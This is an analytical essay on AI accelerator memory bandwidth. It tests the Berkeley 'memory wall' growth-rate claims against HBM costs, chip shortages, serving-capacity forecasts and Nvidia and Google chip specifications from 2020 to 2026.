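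Chen calls launch overhead the binding constraint on the H100, but the test does not establish that. The replay removed about 3 of the 10 milliseconds between the measured time and the minimum, so most of the gap still has no demonstrated cause. The result is also weak evidence about large chatbots, which serve many requests at once, because handling just four requests at a time raised the H100's tokens per second 3.2-fold. Chen cites Gholami only as a co-author of a paper on compressing the KV cache, so the measurements are an independent test of the claim that memory limits decode. They support it well on the L4 but much less on the H100.

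Software also made a large difference on the L4. Storing the weights in about 4 bits instead of 16 should make decode nearly four times faster if memory traffic is the bottleneck. One program came close, cutting decode time from 62 to 17 milliseconds, but two others reduced it only to 45 and 59 milliseconds.

### What the memory costs

A provider that needs more bandwidth can buy more HBM, but HBM has not fallen in price the way electronics usually do. Ma and Patterson report that its price per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth both rose by a factor of 1.35 from 2023 to 2025, as makers stacked more layers of denser memory. From 2022 to 2025, the price of ordinary DDR4 memory fell to 0.54 times its starting level per gigabyte and 0.45 times per unit of bandwidth. Their HBM figures come from a 2024 Citi report, so the last part of the rise was a forecast. All memory prices then surged in 2026,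 but Ma and Patterson expect the prices of the two kinds of memory to keep diverging in the long run.

Ma and Patterson propose, among other things, stacking flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM. One such stack would hold 512 gigabytes, compared with 48 for an HBM4 stack with the same read speed. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it would suit model weights, which do not change during inference, but not a KV cache, which changes with every token. Ma and Patterson use the term "memory wall" without citing Gholami, but the omission means little because their magazine allows only 20 references. Patterson had also worked on the subject much earlier, co-writing the 2009 paper that introduced the roofline model.

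Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52% of chip makers' spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. The share spent on logic dies, which do the calculating, stayed at about 13 or 14%. If all the cost estimates erred in the least favourable direction, HBM's share at the end of 2025 could be as low as 54% or as high as 73%, but it would still be the largest item. Total component spending by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase.

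Supply was also tight. Epoch AI found that these four companies used more than 90% of the world's HBM and of TSMC's advanced packaging capacity in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic production. It inferred that HBM and packaging were the main limits on chip output. The shares alone are weak evidence, because hardly anyone outside AI buys HBM and the four companies would use most of it even if it were plentiful. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives better evidence: all three HBM suppliers had practically sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines. Packaging was the tighter constraint until early 2025 and HBM was afterward, with the shortage expected to last through 2027. This packaging is used largely to place HBM close to the processor, so both bottlenecks come from the effort to feed data to the chips faster.

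Epoch's accounts of these data, which concern how many chips the industry can make, do not mention Gholami, who wrote about chip speed. The two problems are connected because a given supply of HBM can equip fewer chips when each chip needs more memory to keep its arithmetic units busy.

### Forecasts of serving capacity

Forecasters usually measure the world's AI hardware in FLOPS, which can be misleading if memory bandwidth limits decode speed. Two forecasting projects have used bandwidth instead.

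Epoch AI estimated total memory bandwidth by multiplying the shipments of each major AI chip by its bandwidth. The chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, with a range of 68 to 75 million, and the total has grown 4.1-fold a year. That is almost 17-fold over two years, compared with the 1.6-fold increase Gholami gives for successive generations of memory. The total grew faster because companies bought far more chips as well as better ones.

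Epoch AI calls total bandwidth a rough proxy for serving capacity. The same bandwidth can produce very different numbers of tokens, depending on how many requests are processed together and how long they are. Chips with a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second could read the weights of the 72-billion-parameter model about a billion times a second. They would produce about a billion tokens a second if each reading served one request, and almost 300 billion if each served 300 short requests. With long texts, reading the cache would use much of the bandwidth, and the total would be far lower. The bandwidth estimate counts all shipped chips, whether or not they are working, and leaves out smaller makers such as Groq.

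The other project is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean calls total memory bandwidth the most direct measure of inference performance and uses it to estimate how many AI researchers a leading company could run in 2027. He does not name Gholami. He also expected HBM and packaging to limit growth in chip production to about 1.65x a year, and Epoch later identified the same two bottlenecks in its data.

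Dean imagines an inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 720 terabytes a second, 200 times that of an H100. It runs a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, and each copy of the model works with 20,000 tokens. He calculates two extremes for 1,000 such chips.

| | Many copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Batch size | 440 | 10 |
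| Copies on 1,000 chips | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data read per step | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |

The fast arrangement makes each copy 30 times faster but cuts total output to about one-fifteenth. Dean's forecast for early 2027 falls between these extremes, with 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second. By the end of that year he expected 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, helped by more chips and a model one-fifth the size.

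The speed estimates are the weaker part of this forecast. Dean assumes that communication between chips will not slow the fast copies much, but Erdil, in a paper published two months later, found that latency is the main obstacle to fast decoding. Dean's model has 250 layers. With Erdil's figures of four exchanges per layer and 6.8 microseconds per exchange, the delays alone would take 6.8 milliseconds per token and limit a copy to about 150 tokens a second. Custom chips might communicate faster, and speculative decoding could perhaps double the speed, but more memory bandwidth would not remove the delay. Latency matters less for the estimate of 440,000 slow copies, which depends mainly on how much data the chips can store and how fast they can read it.

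## Which trend claims held up, 2021 to 2026

Dean's forecast depended on a guess about how fast each part of a chip would improve. Gholami's two-year rates are one basis for such a guess, and Nvidia has released several generations of chips since he first published them.

### Chips from 2020 to 2026

Nvidia released the A100 on 14 May 2020, according to Epoch AI, ten months before Gholami's essay. By late October 2026 Nvidia listed racks of its newest chip, Rubin, as available. The table below compares these two chips with the main Nvidia chips in between and Google's Ironwood, the seventh version of its TPU. The A100 figures come from a datasheet by NVIDIA (2021) and, for 4-bit arithmetic, an earlier Nvidia sheet. The Rubin figures come from Nvidia's product page, and most of the others come from the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Peak speeds are in trillions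 of operations a second.

| Chip | Released | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Interconnect (TB/s) | 16-bit peak | Peak at lowest precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 40 | 1.56 | 0.6 | 312 | 1,248 (4-bit) |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 0.9 | 990 | 1,980 (8-bit) |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 990 | 1,980 (8-bit) |
| B200 | late 2024 | 192 | 8 | 1.8 | 2,250 | 9,000 to 10,000 (4-bit) |
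| Rubin | October 2026 | 288 | 19.2 | 3.0 | 4,000 | 35,000 (4-bit) |
| Ironwood | November 2025 | 192 | 7.37 | 1.2 | 2,307 | 4,614 (8-bit) |

All the peaks are for dense arithmetic, in which the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia often calculates its headline numbers by assuming that half the weights are zero and that the chip can skip them, which is why it advertises 50,000 for Rubin instead of 35,000.

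The A100 and Rubin are about 6.4 years apart, so each two-year rate is the total growth factor raised to the power 2 ÷ 6.4. Because the A100 has one logic die and Rubin has two in one package, the table gives rates per package and per die.

| Quantity | Total growth | Rate per package | Rate per die | Gholami's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOPS, 16-bit | 12.8x | 2.2x | 1.8x | 3.0x |
| Peak, 4-bit | 28x | 2.8x | 2.3x | 3.0x |
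| Peak, 16-bit on the A100 to 4-bit on Rubin | 112x | 4.4x | 3.5x | 3.0x |
| Memory bandwidth | 12.3x | 2.2x | 1.8x | 1.6x |
| Interconnect bandwidth | 5x | 1.7x | 1.3x | 1.4x |
| Memory capacity | 7.2x | 1.9x | 1.5x | 2x |

At 16-bit precision, the gap between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth hardly changed from Nvidia's A100 to Rubin. The A100 can do 201 operations for each byte it reads from memory, and Rubin can do 208. In between, the ratio rose to 296 on the H100, fell to 206 on the H200 and rose again to 281 on the B200. Nvidia lowered it on the H200 by giving the H100's processor more and faster memory, and on Rubin by using HBM4.

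HBM4 increases memory bandwidth partly by using more data wires. Bandwidth is the number of wires multiplied by the speed of each. The A100 has 5,120 wires, each carrying 2.4 gigabits a second. Rubin's eight HBM4 stacks have 2,048 wires each, or 16,384 in total, and each wire carries 9.4 gigabits a second. On a logarithmic scale, more than a third of the growth in bandwidth came from adding wires, which take up space in the package.

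Nvidia's preliminary June 2026 datasheet for Rubin listed bandwidths of 22 terabytes a second for memory and 3.6 between chips. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported on 31 October that the company had lowered both. The arithmetic figures stayed the same. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, the eight-GPU version had a larger cut, with memory bandwidth across the server falling from 176 to 130 terabytes a second. At the original speed, memory bandwidth would have grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic since 2020.

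At low precision, however, where Nvidia has put most of its effort, arithmetic has outpaced memory bandwidth. From Blackwell, the B200's generation, to Rubin, 16-bit arithmetic became 1.8 times faster, while 4-bit arithmetic for training became 3.5 times faster, according to Wccftech's coverage of the launch. Since the A100, the ratio of arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 2.3, whether compared at 4 bits or at 8, while Gholami's rates would have given a factor of 7.5.

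The ratio of arithmetic throughput to memory bandwidth is 9.1 times as high for Rubin at 4 bits as for the A100 at 16. Comparing the chips at these precisions reflects how people used them, since the A100's 4-bit format handles only integers and most language models of its day ran at 16 bits. The increase seems to vindicate Gholami, but the same bandwidth delivers four times as many 4-bit numbers as 16-bit ones, which reduces the factor to 2.3.

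This has a modest effect on serving. By Erdil's formula, an A100 running a dense model at 8 bits on short texts needs about 200 simultaneous requests before its arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. An H100 needs about 300, and Rubin about 460.

Counting per die instead of per package lowers every growth rate and brings those for memory and interconnect bandwidth close to Gholami's figures. The gap between arithmetic and bandwidth stays the same because both are halved. Neither count is obviously right, since customers buy packages, but a two-die package is partly just two chips sold as one. Nvidia had planned to put four dies in Rubin Ultra, but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reports that the company dropped the plan over manufacturing concerns. The four-die design would have caused a jump in the per-package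 figures, with little of it due to better silicon.

The growth rates depend partly on the starting chip. The A100 also came in an 80-gigabyte version, from November 2020. Starting there cuts the growth in capacity from 1.9x to 1.5x every two years but barely changes the growth in memory bandwidth, at 2.1x. Starting from the H100 gives 3.0x for 8-bit arithmetic, 2.4x for memory bandwidth, 1.8x for interconnect bandwidth and 1.9x for capacity. In each case memory bandwidth grows faster than Gholami's 1.6x.

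Google's chips fit Gholami's argument better. From the TPU v5p of late 2023 to Ironwood two years later, 16-bit arithmetic grew 5.0 times and memory bandwidth 2.7 times. The ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth therefore rose 1.9 times, as his rates imply. This is a single comparison, though, and starting with the v5p favors his argument because, at 166 operations per byte, it had more bandwidth relative to its arithmetic than any Nvidia chip in the table. Every maker's peak figures also need some caution. In one independent test that the survey cites, AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion 16-bit operations a second, compared with an advertised 1,307 trillion.

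The complaint about hardware has the most support on memory capacity. Li, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *FengHuang*, a Microsoft Research design for AI servers with shared memory, report that arithmetic speed per gigabyte rose about 34-fold from Nvidia's V100 to its GB200. Measured at 16 bits on both chips, the rise is only about threefold, so most of the reported increase must come from lower precision or some other change in what they counted. The ratio has still risen, by a factor of 1.8 for 16-bit arithmetic and 3.9 for 4-bit arithmetic between the A100 and Rubin.

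### From eight chips to a rack

Gholami and colleagues reported that interconnect bandwidth grew more slowly than compute or memory bandwidth, and per chip that is still true. The number of chips that fast links connect has changed more. In 2020, the A100 came in servers of 4, 8 or 16 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2020), and traffic between servers went over a much slower network. A Rubin rack connects 72 GPUs at 3 terabytes a second per GPU.

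The total bandwidth of these links rose from 4.8 terabytes a second in an eight-GPU server to 216 in a rack, a 45-fold increase. Faster links account for a factor of five and the larger number of GPUs for a factor of nine. Memory grew even more, from 320 gigabytes to 20.7 terabytes. GPT-3's weights, at 350 gigabytes in 16-bit form, would not have fitted in the server's memory. One Rubin rack could hold a ten-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter and leave three-quarters of its memory for the KV cache.

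At least for serving, this counters the claim that splitting a model across chips only replaces a memory bottleneck with a communication bottleneck. It is expensive, though, because a rack has nine times as many GPUs to buy and power. It helps less with training because large runs use tens of thousands of GPUs, which span many racks, and a Rubin GPU communicates outside its rack at 0.45 terabytes a second, less than a sixth of its speed within the rack.

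### The demand that did not arrive

The claims about models held up much worse. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and took 3.1e23 FLOP to train in 2020. The table below extends the parameter count at 410x every two years and the training compute at 750x, and compares the results with the largest models and training runs reported by each date.

| Date | Parameters at 410x | Largest reported | Training FLOP at 750x | Largest reported |
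|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 72 trillion | 1.6 trillion | 2.3e26 | 2.5e24 |
| Mid-2024 | 29,000 trillion | 1.8 trillion | 1.7e29 | 5e25 |
| Mid-2026 | 12 million trillion | few disclosed | 1.3e32 | 5e26 |

The reported models are Google's Switch Transformer and OpenAI's GPT-4, whose size is an outside estimate. The 2022 training run is Google's PaLM, and the 2026 one is xAI's Grok 4. Training compute reached the level projected for mid-2022 about three years late. It grew roughly 18-fold every two years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is very fast, but far below the 750-fold growth every two years that "AI and Memory Wall" reported.

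Developers have mostly stopped publishing parameter counts. Nvidia uses a ten-trillion-parameter model in a training projection for Rubin. If a model that size existed today, parameter counts would have grown 3.9x every two years since GPT-3. Models would still be outgrowing the memory of a single chip, but by a factor of about 2 every two years, compared with 205 based on Gholami's figures.

Gholami and colleagues wrote that the 410x pace would not be feasible for long "even for large hyperscalar companies". Their published list of language models ends in mid-2020, so any figure for 2022 was already an extrapolation.

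Cost alone would have stopped the trend. A run of 2.3e26 FLOP in three months would have needed about 96,000 A100s working at full speed. At the hardware survey's price of $10,000 to $15,000 each, the chips would have cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion. Real runs achieve less than half of full speed, so the cost would have been more than twice that. Continuing the trend would have required 23 million H100s, costing about $600 billion, for a run in mid-2024, and 17 billion H100s for one in mid-2026.

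The two demand rates also conflict with the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, which researchers at DeepMind proposed in 2022. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Under the rule, a 750-fold increase in compute calls for only 27 times the parameters, and the best model size for a run of 2.3e26 FLOP would be 1.4 trillion parameters. The same compute would have trained a 72-trillion-parameter model on less than one token per hundred parameters.

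Developers then trained small models on even more data, because a small model is cheaper to serve. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. This took more than twice the compute used to train GPT-3, which has about 22 times as many parameters.

Sparse models also broke the link between a model's size and the arithmetic it does for each token. DeepSeek-V3 is much larger than GPT-3 but does about a fifth of the arithmetic per token. Li and colleagues find that arithmetic per token, relative to the memory a model occupies, fell about tenfold from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3. Models grew far more slowly than Gholami forecast, but this shift supports his conclusion because models came to need more memory for each operation while chips continued to offer less.

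### The figures in circulation

Speakers at industry events still cite the old rates, often in altered form. At MEMCON, a memory conference in March 2024, a Microsoft manager said that language models had grown 750-fold in two years, while memory bandwidth had grown 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold, according to Data Science Central's *Some takeways after MEMCON 2024*. The two bandwidth figures match the Berkeley rates. The 750-fold figure is the Berkeley rate for training compute, which either the speaker or the reporter presented as growth in model size.

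At the same event, a co-founder of Eliyan, which sells technology for linking chips, said that processing speed had risen 30,000-fold in 20 years, while memory and interconnect bandwidth had each risen 30-fold. The corresponding figures in the 2024 paper are 60,000 for processing speed, 100 for memory bandwidth and 30 for interconnect bandwidth. Eliyan's figures therefore show processing speed growing 1,000 times as much as memory bandwidth, compared with 600 times in the paper. For interconnect, the part the company sells, the ratio is also 1,000, half the paper's 2,000.

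Another figure for model growth is 240x every two years. *内存瓶颈难破？*, by 赵, takes this figure from a Bank of America note on an AI infrastructure conference in September 2026, which compares it with about 2x growth in memory bandwidth and capacity. People usually credit the 240x to the Berkeley group, and it probably comes from an early version of the essay, but the 2024 paper gives 410x. Neither rate matches the growth of real models. At 240x, the largest model of mid-2022 would have had 42 trillion parameters. The note is for investors and also describes products from companies whose shares they might buy: Qualcomm's memory stacked directly on a processor, and SK Hynix's stacked flash with ten times the capacity of HBM.

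황 (2026), in *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM" [핫칩스 2026]*, reports a talk at the Hot Chips conference on 23 August by Raghu Sreeramaneni, who works on HBM design at Micron. He said that AI computing grows about 3x every two years and HBM bandwidth less than 2x, and warned that the memory wall could get worse. His computing figure is close to the 2.8x for low-precision arithmetic from the A100 to Rubin. His bandwidth figure is too low for a whole package, but it fits a single stack of HBM, which is what Micron sells. Bandwidth per stack grew 1.9x every two years, and package bandwidth grew faster because the A100 had five stacks and Rubin has eight.

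Sreeramaneni also explained why makers cannot simply add more HBM. According to 财联社's *美光研究员警告：内存墙依然存在 HBM无法跟上计算速度的提升* (2026), memory makes up about 90% of the silicon in a package with two GPU dies and eight 12-layer stacks of HBM4. HBM uses about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DDR5 memory for the same capacity. Heat is also hard to remove, because the bottom layer of a stack produces the most while the cooling sits on top.

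Micron and Samsung gain if customers believe that memory is the bottleneck. At a Citi conference in September, Samsung forecast that zHBM, a future design that stacks memory in three dimensions with the processor, would give four to eight times the performance per GPU of HBM5, which is also unreleased. According to Wallstreetcn's report on the conference, Amazon described memory bandwidth per dollar as the main advantage of its Trainium chips. These are sales targets, not evidence about past trends. Samsung also helped fund the Berkeley work. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge that it funded Gholami and that Intel, Apple and others sponsored Keutzer's laboratory. The funding matters little because the hardware rates are easy to check against datasheets.

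### Nvidia's case for joint design

Nvidia has the opposite interest, since it buys HBM and sells complete systems. In the company blog post *More Performance From Every Byte*, published on 5 November, Elmeleegy (2026) argues that designing chips, network, storage and software together gets more out of the same memory. HBM capacity per GPU rose by about 3% from Blackwell Ultra, a later version of the B200's generation, to Rubin. Between the same generations, output per dollar rose by up to 30 times on AgentX, a benchmark of AI agents from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

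Most of the methods are familiar: 4-bit weights and cache, a model spread over 72 GPUs, and software that moves idle conversations to cheaper storage. Elmeleegy also argues that more memory lets a GPU serve more users, but they all share its bandwidth. Past a certain point, which he calls the memory wall, replies become too slow and any further capacity is wasted.

The benchmark shows that memory capacity per GPU is a poor guide to how much a system can produce. It does not show that memory stopped mattering, because only capacity stayed flat. Memory bandwidth per GPU rose by a factor of 2.4 between the two generations, from 8 to 19.2 terabytes a second, and NVLink became 1.7 times faster. If output were proportional to memory bandwidth, a factor of about 12 would remain to be explained by faster arithmetic, storage, software and price, whose effects the comparison does not separate.

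The "up to" also matters, because serving costs rise steeply near a system's top speed. Comparing two systems at a speed the older one can barely reach therefore gives a much larger ratio than comparing them at a lower speed. Other figures for Rubin are lower. Nvidia reports that the cloud company CoreWeave measured 10 times the output per megawatt of the first Blackwell racks on the model DeepSeek-R1. Nvidia also projects a tenfold gain for eight-GPU servers, but that comparison has Rubin skipping zeros and the B200 not skipping them.

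Nvidia appears to take the bandwidth problem seriously. In December 2025 it licensed the technology of Groq, whose chips keep all their data in fast memory on the processor, in a deal that press reports valued at about $20 billion. Nvidia now sells racks of Groq chips to run beside Rubin, and projects up to 35 times more output per megawatt for the largest models with them. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to pay more than $10 billion for computing capacity from Cerebras, whose processor is the size of a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory on it. Both designs give up a lot of memory capacity to gain bandwidth.
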